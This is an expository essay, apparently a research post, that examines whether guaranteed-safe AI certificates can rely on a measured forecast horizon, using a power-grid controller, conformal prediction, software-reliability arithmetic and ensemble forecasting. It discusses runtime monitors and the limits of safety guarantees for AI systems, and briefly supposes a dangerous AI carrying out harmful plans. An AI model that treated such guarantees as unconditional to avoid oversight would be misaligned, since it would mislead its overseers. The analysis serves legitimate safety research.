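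Ammann's example is a check on whether a new virus can infect people. Dickson doubts that anyone could predict this without simulating a human body. Ammann replies that it would be enough to compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Because the check is so cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It needs no measured horizon because it doesn't forecast anything hour by hour. Many other safety claims may not need one either, but the grid controller's does, because it is about what several million people will do by tomorrow night.

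Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann also quotes, objects that proving safety in an open world would take "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible". (Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, not chance.) This objection is too strong as stated. An error band that is too wide still gives a sound guarantee, so the operator only has to know that the band is wide enough, not the exact distribution of forecast errors. But the evidence that it is wide enough is again the record of past errors.

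A band set by physical limits needs no such record. The load cannot fall below zero, and it cannot for long exceed what the network's fuses and breakers will carry. This band holds at every lead time, so the horizon is unlimited, but no controller could pass verification against loads that vary so widely. A guarantee this loose is *vacuous*, meaning true but useless. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. That is a sweeping verdict, and engineers do have physical limits tighter than fuse ratings for some quantities. For the load, though, it is hard to see where a band of 5%, or even 15%, could come from except data.

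One of Ammann's examples rests on the same sort of evidence. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, but approximating it with three extra simulated springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified error bound, and she suggests that a monitor could switch the robot to a backup controller if the data departed from it. The reason to trust the springs is that they have worked so far, which is also the operator's reason to trust a 24-hour horizon.

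She limits the approach to domains that science understands well and that chaos does not dominate, and names electricity grids as a good fit. It suits human behaviour less, in her view, unless something like the law of large numbers makes individual choices average out. The load on a grid is a sum over millions of customers, so this sounds promising. Averaging removes only independent errors, however. Let the forecast for each of n equally large customers have a relative error with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two customers' errors. The relative error in the total load then has standard deviation

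$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

With a million customers, σ = 50% and no correlation, the error in the total is 0.05%. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 5%, which is the operator's whole tolerance. A cold front that arrives three hours before the forecast time could easily produce that much correlation, because it makes everyone turn up the heating together. To get a horizon from the law of large numbers, the operator therefore needs to know how correlated individual prediction errors are at each lead time, not just how large they are, and can learn this only by measuring.

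### A dangerous AI as evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues also answered that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate enough models are possible. This inference is shaky even before considering horizons. An agent can carry out a long plan reliably without predicting far ahead, as long as it observes the results and corrects its course. A yacht can cross an ocean using weather forecasts that are good for five days. Such an agent's success would be evidence of a good short-range model and frequent correction. Proponents could accept this and point out that a grid controller also corrects itself, which is one reason short certificates may be enough. A dangerous AI's model might also be accurate about what its plan depends on but inaccurate about what a safety specification depends on.

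For a measured horizon, though, the main problem is that the argument shows at most that an accurate model can exist, whereas the horizon H is a fact about the particular model in use. Even if the operator owns a load model that is accurate for ten days, they can't know this without comparing its forecasts with outcomes ten days later or finding other evidence about its errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede something similar about their Level 4 world models, which have a formal proof from physical law. In a footnote, they say that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that people can't deduce from physics alone and have to infer from observations. The grid operator likewise has to estimate tonight's weather from instruments.

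### What explicit assumptions achieve

The remaining and most general answer in the 2024 paper is that every safety strategy rests on fallible assumptions, and that a world model simply makes them explicit. Ammann adds that guaranteed-safe AI does not clearly need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

This answers the charge of concealment well, at least when the certificate prints the premise where people will read it. If the premise is "The load will stay within 5% of the forecast for 24 hours", a regulator can question it, and meter readings can show within a day if it is wrong. An engineer who knows that a new smelter is about to open can explain why it may soon be false. A report that testers attacked a system for months and found nothing serious also depends on future conditions, but it may never mention them.

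Stating the premise openly doesn't answer the charge that nobody can verify it in advance, since writing an assumption down adds no evidence for it. Two years of backtests support the 24-hour horizon equally well whether it appears in a formal proof or in an email from the forecasting department. If readers trust it more because it appears in a proof, the data don't justify that extra trust. This may be the best reason to worry about measured horizons, because it can happen even when every assumption is stated.

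The claim that every strategy relies on assumptions also weakens its proponents' case against testing. Dalrymple and colleagues reject purely empirical assurance partly because it has to rely on "relatively strong assumptions". If the claim is true, testing can't be disqualified merely for relying on assumptions, and the question is whose assumptions are weaker or easier to check.

World models can do well in that comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders still had to measure the strength of steel and the force of the wind, but with a theory they knew which measurements mattered and how to use them.

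Skalse also gives the example of a bridge. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling everything about the earth's climate. How often stronger earthquakes strike is a separate question for seismologists, and the answer doesn't affect the proof. The equivalent theorem for the grid is that the controller keeps the supply up under any load within 5% of the forecast, and this holds however good the forecast is. The operator needs the measured horizon only to add that the load *will* stay within 5% until tomorrow midnight. That claim is not part of the theorem, just as a prediction that no stronger earthquake will strike this century is not part of the proof about the bridge.

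### Why would anyone monitor a guarantee?

In the same comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He complains that advocates say the approach suits closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He admits that different people often make the two arguments.

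His remark about monitoring depends on what "guarantee" means. If it means that harm will not happen, a monitor is a waste of money. If it means that harm is improbable while a stated condition holds, a monitor is useful for checking that condition. Dalrymple and colleagues plainly intend the conditional meaning. They warn that designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time" and want the relevant parts of the world model to be open to audit or to monitoring during operation. Monitoring is therefore consistent with a conditional guarantee. But an operator who installs a monitor and still advertises a one-in-a-million risk, without stating the condition, is presenting a conditional guarantee as an unconditional one.

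The two sides may be closer than this suggests. *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum, includes an earlier exchange between Hatfield-Dodds and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. He had offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve a problem about a network that recognises handwritten digits, which he thought far easier than proving an advanced AI safe. Kosoy replied that he was attacking a straw man. The theorems she wants would rest on general assumptions about the world and about people, and engineers would then track the differences between models and reality and make sure they were bounded or irrelevant. Hatfield-Dodds apologised for being unclear and agreed that formal specification is a real advance on informal argument, though "only as good as the assumptions". He also said that a mixture of formal and empirical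 analysis could be very valuable. The sum of a proved δ and a measured η is such a mixture.

### The older quarrel about computer programs

Computer scientists had much of this argument between 1979 and 1989, over whether anyone can prove a program correct. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) began it. The paper argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result, which exposes mistakes. It also argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this with them. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, comments under Ammann's post that this article set computer science back by decades.

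Small proof checkers have since removed much of the difficulty, because a machine's accuracy doesn't drop when the work is tedious. But they don't check whether the premises are true. The 24-hour horizon is one of those premises, and the main protection against a mistake in it is still colleagues who read, question and reuse the backtest.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) focused on the model rather than the proof. A program acts on a model of the world, and a correctness proof shows that the program meets a specification written in terms of that model, but not that the model fits the world. Smith gives the example of an American early-warning radar in Greenland that picked up the rising moon in October 1960 and reported a Soviet missile attack. Its designers had not allowed for the moon, so a proof that the system met their specification would not have prevented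 the false alarm.

Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. But a program running on a machine is a physical process, he argued, so only observation can establish how it behaves, and never with certainty. Several prominent computer scientists wrote angry letters in response. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) responded more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treating the problem as one that arises throughout applied mathematics. In his view, a theorem about a model of a computer is a genuine theorem, but it doesn't show that the computer resembles the model, and people go wrong when they confuse the two.

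Barwise's answer applies to the grid as well as to computers, but the grid's premise is much less reliable. A verified program depends on the processor carrying out instructions as its manual describes. Processors nearly always do, and one that works now will very probably still work tomorrow. The grid's premise would fail on one day in 250 even at the optimistic figure of 0.4%, and it becomes less reliable with every hour of lead time. Someone could reasonably dismiss Fetzer's doubts about processors as pedantic and still have the same doubts about a load forecast.

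Omohundro bases his own defence on engineering practice. He writes that every engineering discipline deals with a complicated world and has developed models that make its problems simple enough for people to solve. Semiconductor engineers, for instance, follow design rules that give strong guarantees that their chips will behave as intended. But chip makers choose the materials and operating voltage, state a temperature range, and discard chips that fail inspection, so they can largely keep the chips within the conditions for which their models are good. A grid operator can choose how much generation to hold in reserve, but has no such control over the weather or how customers respond to it.

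### Models of open systems

A load forecast is more like an earth scientist's model than a processor manual. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. Natural systems are open, meaning that the modeller never knows all the inputs and outside influences can always enter. Different models can also reproduce the same data, and two errors within one model can cancel. Observations can partly confirm a model, but a good fit to past data does not guarantee an equally good fit in the future. Oreskes and her colleagues worried that words such as "verified" and "validated" mislead people who base public decisions on these models.

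Cancelling errors could easily arise on the grid. Suppose that on winter evenings the load model underestimates heating by 3% of total load and overestimates a steelworks by the same amount. The backtest shows no error. Then the steelworks closes and the operator correctly deletes it from the model. Nothing now cancels the heating error, which takes up more than half of the 5% tolerance even though heating has not changed.

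Still, a horizon requires less than the kind of verification that Oreskes and her co-authors thought impossible. The operator does not need a true model, only one whose error stays below 5% for 24 hours. A false model may do that for years, so the existence of rival models that fit the same data is not in itself an objection. Their point about the future still applies, because the proof requires the model to predict well over 24 hours tomorrow, and the backtest confirms only that it did so in the past. How strongly it confirms this depends on how varied the test days were.

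### Where the disagreement stands

One could still argue that a safety claim resting on a measured horizon should not be called a "proof". Dickson and Fetzer come closest to this position, although neither was writing about horizons. A commenter on Ammann's post who works on guaranteed-safe AI gives them some support, saying that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the approach is one imperfect layer of protection among several. The worry about language is serious, because people who hear that someone has proved the grid safe will think of the grid and not of a conditional theorem about a model. Taken strictly, however, the position would also forbid engineers to say that they had proved anything about a real bridge, because they had to measure the strength of the steel.

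Others would call the horizon an ordinary engineering premise. This view fits Omohundro and Barwise, and also Skalse's remark, in a discussion of interpretable programs, that all knowledge must in some way rest on statistical regularities. But it is not fully convincing, because measured premises are not all equally reliable. Engineers have tested steel for well over a century under conditions they control, while the operator has 730 days of load data from a country whose habits are changing.

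The third view accepts a measured horizon only when the certificate labels it as measured and somebody monitors it. Ammann's proposal and the 2024 paper are close to this view because both include explicit assumptions, runtime checks and a backup. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by an international group of AI scientists, also describes guarantees "given specified assumptions". Even Hatfield-Dodds, who likes monitors and mixed formal and empirical analysis, might accept such a certificate if nobody called it a guarantee. Labels and monitoring still leave open how much the operator can justifiably claim about day 731 from a clean record of 730 days.

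## Can statistics turn a measured horizon into a theorem?

On one condition, past forecast errors can support a theorem about the next day, although a clean record of 730 days does not prove that day 731 will be clean. The theorem holds whatever distribution the errors follow and however poor the forecasting model is. The method is *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and several collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s. Robotics researchers now use it to derive safety guarantees from measured forecast errors. If its condition held on the grid, the envelope failure probability η would have a proved limit instead of an estimated one.

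### How the method works

Suppose the operator fixes the horizon H at 24 hours and η at 5% before looking at any results, and has 730 day-long windows that nobody used to fit the model.

1. For each window, find the forecast error at every hour up to H and keep the largest. This is the window's score.
2. Sort the 730 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 731 by 1 − η and round up. For η = 5% this gives 695.
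4. Take the 695th smallest score, C, and draw a band of ±C around tomorrow's forecast.

In general, with n past scores R₁, …, Rₙ and a new score Rₙ₊₁, the theorem is

$$P(R_{n+1} \le C) \ge 1-\eta, \qquad C = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\eta)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } R_1,\dots,R_n,$$

provided that the n + 1 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if someone reorders them. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker requirement. Because each score is the largest error on the path, a new score below C means that the load stays inside the band at every hour until H.

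If the 731 scores are exchangeable, tomorrow's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking (ignoring ties). It lands among the lowest 695 with probability 695/731, or 95.1%, and whenever it does, it is no larger than C. This proof doesn't depend on how good the forecasting model is, but a bad model will have a wide band.

The grid's backtest error at 24 hours was 4.6%. If those errors were normally distributed, the forecast would miss by more than 9% at that hour alone on one day in 20. So C would be at least about 9% of load, nearly twice the 5% that the operator holds in reserve. Errors would exceed a 5% band on more than a quarter of days, so with that band the method could support an η no lower than about 28%.

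η also has a lower limit of 1/731, or about 0.14%, because the rank in step 3 cannot usefully exceed 730. At that limit, the band is as wide as the largest error on record. For any smaller η, the rank is 731, but there are only 730 scores. The method sets the missing score to infinity, so the band allows every possible load.

### From a band to a safe plan

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to robots and self-driving cars that move among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and comparing its predictions with recorded walks gives the errors. If the car has to stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, the planner keeps it at least 0.5 + C metres from the pedestrian's *predicted* position. The real distance is then at least 0.5 metres whenever the pedestrian is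 within C metres of that position.

They prove that a plan which meets this requirement until the end of the mission is safe with at least the probability the user chose. In the grid's notation, the harm bound δ is zero while the envelope holds, and η is all the remaining risk. They call the controller "provably safe", and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same phrase for its planners. The phrase is fair if the next pedestrians come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the car's movements do not change how pedestrians walk, but this kind of assumption often fails once an AI acts on its predictions. Lindemann and colleagues cite related uses in verification, where conformal prediction bounds the set of states a system can reach or limits how often a monitor misses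 a failure.

One method builds a separate region for each of the T time steps instead of scoring the whole path at once. It allows each region a failure probability of η/T, so that the total chance of failure is at most η. The regions can start small and grow with lead time, but the method needs a lot of data. With 24 hourly steps and 730 windows, η/24 has to be at least 1/731, so η cannot go below 3.3%. Even when η is 5%, the region for each hour is set by the largest error on record for that hour. Scoring the whole path allows η to be as low as 0.14% with the same windows. It can also produce a band that widens with lead time if the operator divides each hour's error by a typical error for that hour, calculated from other data, before taking the largest.

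Lindemann and colleagues admit that a plan for the entire mission may be overcautious, or impossible to find, because the regions become large at long lead times. Robot planners can freeze when no path avoids every place a pedestrian might be. Lindemann and colleagues propose replanning at each step with new observations.

A later application also does without known physics. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) studied controllers that steer directly from camera images, using a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car. A neural network estimates from recent frames the probability that the system will still be safe some number of frames later. For the racing car, they collected 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, the conformal step and testing.

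The conformal step bounds the error in the estimated probabilities. Mao and colleagues sort held-out predictions into bins of equal size and draw many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they measure the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the fraction of cases that were safe. They use the 95% conformal quantile of these gaps as the bin's error bound. On test data, the bounds contained the true gap 96.24% of the time for the racing car, 96.09% for the cart and 98.52% for the physical car, against a target of 95%.

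The bounds averaged 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points. For a racing car with a predicted 99% chance of staying on the track, a bound of 9.2 points supports a claim of only about 90%, well short of the 99.6% the grid operator hoped for. The coverage figures can also look good while the underlying predictor gets worse. The simplest racing-car predictor misclassified 27% of unsafe situations as safe at 60 frames ahead and 54% at 180. Conformal prediction accounts for this decline by widening the bounds, but it doesn't lengthen the horizon.

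### An average over operators and days

Conformal guarantees are averages, and someone deciding whether to trust tonight's forecast may care what they average over. Mao and colleagues guarantee an average within each bin, and strictly speaking, their theorem applies only to another random sample from the same bin.

The probability in the theorem is an average over possible past records as well as new cases, as Lindemann and colleagues explain in a footnote. If many operators each collect 730 independent windows and use their largest recorded error as the band, their average miss rate is 1/731, or 0.14%. Some will have recorded unusually small errors over their two years, so their bands will be too narrow. For 95% of operators, the true miss rate is below 0.41%. The two figures are consistent because 0.14% is the average over operators, while 0.41% is a limit that one operator can state with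 95% confidence.

A probability that holds on average can be far off after a clean record, as an artificial case shows. Suppose that exactly one of 731 days breaks a 5% band and that its position is random. The days are exchangeable, and the chance that the bad day comes last is 1/731. But an operator who knows this setup and has seen 730 clean days can be certain that tomorrow is the bad one. Real grids don't work like this, but exchangeability alone doesn't rule the case out, whereas independence does.

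The guarantee also holds only on average across different kinds of day. If a band misses on 5% of days, all the misses could fall in winter. Since winter is a quarter of the year, the band would then miss on 20% of winter days. The theorem would still hold over the year, but the band would be least reliable in the season when most people would most want the guarantee.

One response, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, is to divide the days into groups and run the method separately in each. It needs exchangeability only within a group, but the groups soon become small. Two winters contain about 180 days, so the lowest η for winter is 1/181, or 0.55%. If the record includes six Mondays during a cold spell, the lowest η for such a Monday is 1/7, or 14%. A group defined by every detail of tonight has no past members, so its band is infinite. A useful promise about tonight specifically requires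 an assumption that links it to other nights.

### One history instead of many

Mao and colleagues stress that each of their data points comes from an independent run and that they do not apply the method to successive moments of one run. A simulator can restart a racing car thousands of times, but the grid operator has only one country's history, which amounts to a single run.

Starting a forecast every hour instead of every midnight would give the operator more windows without any new weather or behaviour. Two years would then contain 17,520 windows, and the floor on η would seem to drop from 0.14% to 0.006%. But neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 hours, so one bad evening can break two dozen windows in a row.

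Windows that don't overlap can still depend on one another. A cold spell may last most of a week, and a model that underestimates heating on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. Suppose the weather comes in five-day spells and all the days in a spell succeed or fail together. The 730 windows then amount to 146 independent observations. If none of them failed, the 95% limit on η would be 2.0%, about five times the figure for independent days.

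Trends are a different problem. They break exchangeability, which implies that the worst day on record is as likely to be the first as the last. If customers are steadily buying heat pumps that the model doesn't account for, recent days and tomorrow are more likely to be the worst than earlier days.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on real electricity data. They used prices and demand in New South Wales and Victoria to predict the power transferred between the two states over two and a half years between 1996 and 1999. They kept only the hours from 9 a.m. to noon, to remove the daily cycle, which left 3,444 time points. With a target of 90% coverage, standard conformal prediction covered 85.2%, so it missed 14.8% of the time instead of 10%. When they shuffled the same data into random order, which makes them exchangeable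 by construction, coverage rose to 89.9%. Most of the loss came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier.

The same paper proves a limit on this loss. For two probability distributions, the *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let R be the sequence of n past scores followed by tomorrow's, and let Rⁱ be the same sequence with tomorrow's score and day i's score swapped. Then

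$$P(\text{miss}) \le \eta + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(R, R^{i}).$$

If no statistical test could detect the swaps, the extra term is zero and the original theorem holds. If the days are independent but their distributions drift, each term is at most twice the distance between day i and tomorrow. An average distance of 1% could therefore add as much as 2 percentage points to the error. An operator who wanted η = 5% would be guaranteed an error of at most 7%, and one who wanted 0.14% would be guaranteed at most 2.14%, about 15 times the target. Barber and colleagues note that such an added loss may be substantial when the target error is very small, which is the usual case in safety work.

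Nobody knows the distance, because one of the two distributions is tomorrow's. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that coverage cannot be guaranteed under arbitrary shifts and that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the densities of both distributions. It explores other ways to quantify the loss of coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces the total variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the chances that the score falls below each possible value. This distance is often much smaller, and the paper gives a case where it supports a 90% guarantee that the older bound cannot. A certificate would still need a number for how far tomorrow differs from the past, which the 730 scores do not provide.

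The operator can give recent days more weight. Barber and colleagues used weights that shrink by 1% with each step into the past, and coverage on the Australian data recovered to 89.0%. If the distance from tomorrow grows by at most ε with each day further back, these weights keep the loss below 200ε. For the grid, though, the weights reduce 730 windows to the equivalent of about 100, which raises the floor on η from 0.14% to 1%. To keep the loss below a tenth of a percentage point, ε could be at most five in a million per day. Barber and colleagues think that a rough idea of the drift is usually enough to choose sensible weights, and their experiments support this, but a proof needs an actual value for ε. They add that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if tomorrow bears no resemblance to the past.

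Shift also affects the neural networks that classify situations as safe or unsafe. Mao and colleagues tested a racing-car evaluator on 500 images that differed strongly from its training data. The share of unsafe images that it classified as safe rose from 0.42% to 52.78%. Adapting the network during operation reduced this share to 7.07%. For journeys unlike any in the training data, Mao and colleagues expect the predicted probabilities to reflect more uncertainty and the conformal intervals to widen. This may happen, but the theorem does not imply it, because all the error bounds come from the old data.

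### Controlling the long run

Gibbs and Candès (2021) accept that the days will change and adjust the band as results come in. Barber and colleagues describe the idea informally: if recent bands have covered too few outcomes, make the next ones wider, and if too many, narrower. A simple version shows what this achieves. Let a_t be the miss rate that the operator aims for on day t, let m_t be 1 if the band misses that day and 0 if it doesn't, and let γ be a small step size. Each day the operator sets

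$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\eta - m_t).$$

A miss lowers a_t, which widens the band, and every success raises it slightly. If a_t falls to 0 or below, the band becomes infinite and cannot miss, so a_t has to rise again. If it reaches 1, the band is empty and certain to miss, so a_t has to fall. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it starts between 0 and 1, adding up the changes over T days gives

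$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \eta\right| \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of days, even one chosen by an adversary. With γ = 0.05 and T = 730, the right-hand side is 2.9 percentage points, so an operator who aims to miss on 5% of days is certain to miss on between 2.1% and 7.9% of them over two years.

The inequality controls the long-run miss rate. All the misses could come in one month, followed by a year of very wide bands that restores the average. A useless rule could also satisfy it by issuing an infinite band on 95% of days and an empty one on the rest. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive regions to build a safety filter for planners that work among moving agents, where frequent feedback makes the approach attractive. But a long-run average is too weak to serve as a premise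 about the next 24 hours on a grid.

### Choosing the horizon after seeing the results

All of this assumed that the operator fixed H before looking at the scores, but in practice operators look first. The grid's 24-hour horizon came from an error curve that crossed the tolerance at about 27 hours, and an operator who just reads off the crossing leaves no margin for luck. If the true crossing were at 23 hours, two fairly favorable years could easily have moved the measured crossing to 27.

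The problem grows with the number of set-ups the operator tries. Suppose there are 20 candidates, which differ in model version, starting hour, band and horizon, and the operator certifies any that goes through 730 windows without a breach. Suppose also that each has a true η of 0.5%, slightly above the 0.41% that the certificate will state. Each then has a 2.6% chance of having no breaches. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one had no breaches would be 41%. Results from the same days are partly correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still be above the 5% that the certificate implies.

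The operator can solve this by choosing a set-up on one part of the record and certifying it on another part that was not used in the choice. Mao and colleagues, who have enough data to do this, tune on one dataset and take the guarantee from a second. If the grid operator used the first year for choosing and the second for certifying, 365 clean windows would give a 95% limit of 0.82%, twice the figure for the full record.

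If only the horizon is being chosen, the operator can test horizons in a fixed order from short to long. The operator sets the band and the pass mark in advance, tests one hour, then two, then three, stops at the first failure, and certifies the last horizon that passed. Let h* be the shortest horizon whose true η is above the limit. To certify h* or anything longer, the operator must pass the test at h*, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% test. This method needs no correction for the number of horizons tested, and every test can use the same 730 windows.

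A path that breaks the band by hour 12 has also broken it by hour 24, so the number of windows with a break cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. With one band, one pass mark and whole-path scores, picking the longest horizon that passes therefore gives the same answer as testing horizons in the fixed order. Choosing H this way creates no selection problem, but also trying several models or bands on the same windows does.

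### Three million days

If the days were independent and alike, two years of data (730 windows) without a breach would give a 95% upper limit on η of 0.41%. The chance of n windows without a breach is (1 − η)ⁿ, and the limit is the η for which this chance equals 5%, roughly 3/n. A single breach would raise the limit to 0.65%.

| Limit on η | Failure-free windows for 95% confidence | Years, at one window a day | Windows for a finite conformal band |
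|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% | 730 | 2 | 243 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.2 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 82 | 9,999 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 8,200 | 999,999 |

The operator would need about 8,200 years of perfect forecasts, in a country that did not change, to match the proved harm bound of one in a million. A thousand grids could collect the same number of windows in about eight years, but only if they did not share weather, suppliers or software.

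Engineers have long known this arithmetic from work on aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, so observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

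They also examined ways around the problem, such as multiplying small probabilities. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the rate of simultaneous failures would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the true rate might be 10⁻⁵, and a year of testing would most likely not reveal it. The grid operator would make the same mistake by multiplying the chance of a bad forecast by the chance that the reserve generators fail to start, because a hard frost can cause both.

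Running tests faster than real time is another way to deal with the problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for their 10⁻⁹ requirement. A controller that receives one forecast a day fits this case, and its operator could run the code on millions of invented days. But those days would have to come from a model of the load, because real data accumulates at only one day per day, and the horizon was supposed to establish how accurate such a model is. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly observe that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests of software feasible, and that the main doubts are now whether the test equipment and the judgement of each result can be trusted.

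### What prior knowledge can add

Their original paper of 1993 treats the problem in Bayesian terms. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it survives a further time t is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

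When t equals t₀, this is one half. For the grid, two clean years would give about even odds of two more. An observer who wants even odds of a million clean days has to watch a million clean days first or start with a strong belief. In one of their examples, the observer can test for only a thousandth of the required time and essentially has to believe the conclusion beforehand.

Such a belief needs scientific support, and Littlewood and Strigini review the usual kinds of evidence. A good history with similar products helps only modestly. If a method has succeeded in n out of n earlier projects and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a forecasting team whose last ten certified horizons all held, the expected chance that the next one holds is 11/12. Formal proofs can support strong claims about a design, but not about how well the model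 behind them fits reality.

Load forecasts have one advantage over software because their errors are continuous. Programs fail on particular combinations of inputs, often without warning, and testers cannot assume that nearby inputs behave alike. A day with a 4.9% error counts as clean under a 5% limit, but the operator can see that it nearly breached. If the operator assumes a shape for the distribution of errors, they can use every day's error, not just the number of breaches, to estimate the chance of a large error.

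The result then depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors at 24 hours are normal with a standard deviation of 4.6%, a band that fails once in a million days is about 22% of load. If they follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, whose tails fall off exponentially, the band is about 45%. With normal errors, the largest in 730 days would be around 15%, so the data would include no errors as large as either band. Physical knowledge, such as how much heating the country has installed, could help estimate how often such large errors occur, but a curve that only fits the middle of the data cannot.

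A more general Bayesian route is the one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, where an AI system weighs many rival theories instead of trusting one world model. Write P(i | data) for the current probability of theory i, P(harm | i) for the chance of harm that it predicts from an action, and P(i*) for the prior weight of the true theory, the probability it had before any data. With probability at least 1 − β, the following holds at every time and for every action:

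$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{truth}) \le \max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\,P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\beta\,P(i^*)}.$$

This works because the data are unlikely to count strongly against the true theory. The probability that its posterior weight ever falls below β times its prior weight is at most β. The days need not be exchangeable, since a theory can describe a grid that changes. But the bound is inversely proportional to the true theory's prior weight. If that weight is one in a thousand and β is 5%, the bound is 20,000 times the largest product of any theory's probability and its predicted harm. To get a harm bound of 0.4%, that product would have to be below two in ten million for every theory. If the true theory has no prior weight, there is no bound at all. For the grid, this replaces the premise that tomorrow resembles the past with the premise that the right theory of the load is already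 among those considered.

Some researchers draw less pessimistic conclusions from these numbers. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, from their earlier paper. Littlewood and Strigini had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

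Their 1993 paper also suggests designing the surrounding system so that no component has to meet a requirement that nobody can demonstrate. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate, redundant protection. For the grid, this would mean accepting an η of around 0.4%, if the days are independent enough to support even that, and building a system that can survive a forecast failure about every eight months.

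## Does agreement among forecasts show that the model is right?

A backtest of the grid's load model gains only one window a day, while an ensemble produces dozens of forecasts every night. On some nights these forecasts nearly coincide, but their agreement may not mean that tonight's forecast is good, so it is a doubtful basis for certifying a longer horizon. Weather forecasters have the longest experience with judging forecasts by their agreement, and AI weather models have recently given them new reasons to distrust this practice.

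### When spread should match error

Forecasters call an ensemble *reliable* if the real outcome behaves statistically like one more member. Suppose that on a given night the M members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The squared error of the ensemble mean is then σ²(1 + 1/M) on average, and the squared spread is σ²(1 − 1/M). Averaging over many nights gives the *spread–error relation*:

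$$\frac{\text{mean squared spread}}{\text{mean squared error of the ensemble mean}} = \frac{M-1}{M+1}.$$

After taking square roots, the spread should be 98% of the error with 50 members and 90% with ten.

Suppose the grid operator's ensemble has ten members and the forecast is their mean. In the backtest, the spread was 90% of the error at one hour, which is what a reliable ten-member ensemble should show. At 24 hours it was 63%, which would be normal only for an ensemble of two or three members. The spread is therefore about right for the next hour and much too narrow for the next day. If the operator took the 24-hour spread of 2.9% as the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, they would expect the load to be outside the 5% band at that hour on about 8% of days. Using the measured error of 4.6% instead, they would expect this on 28% of days.

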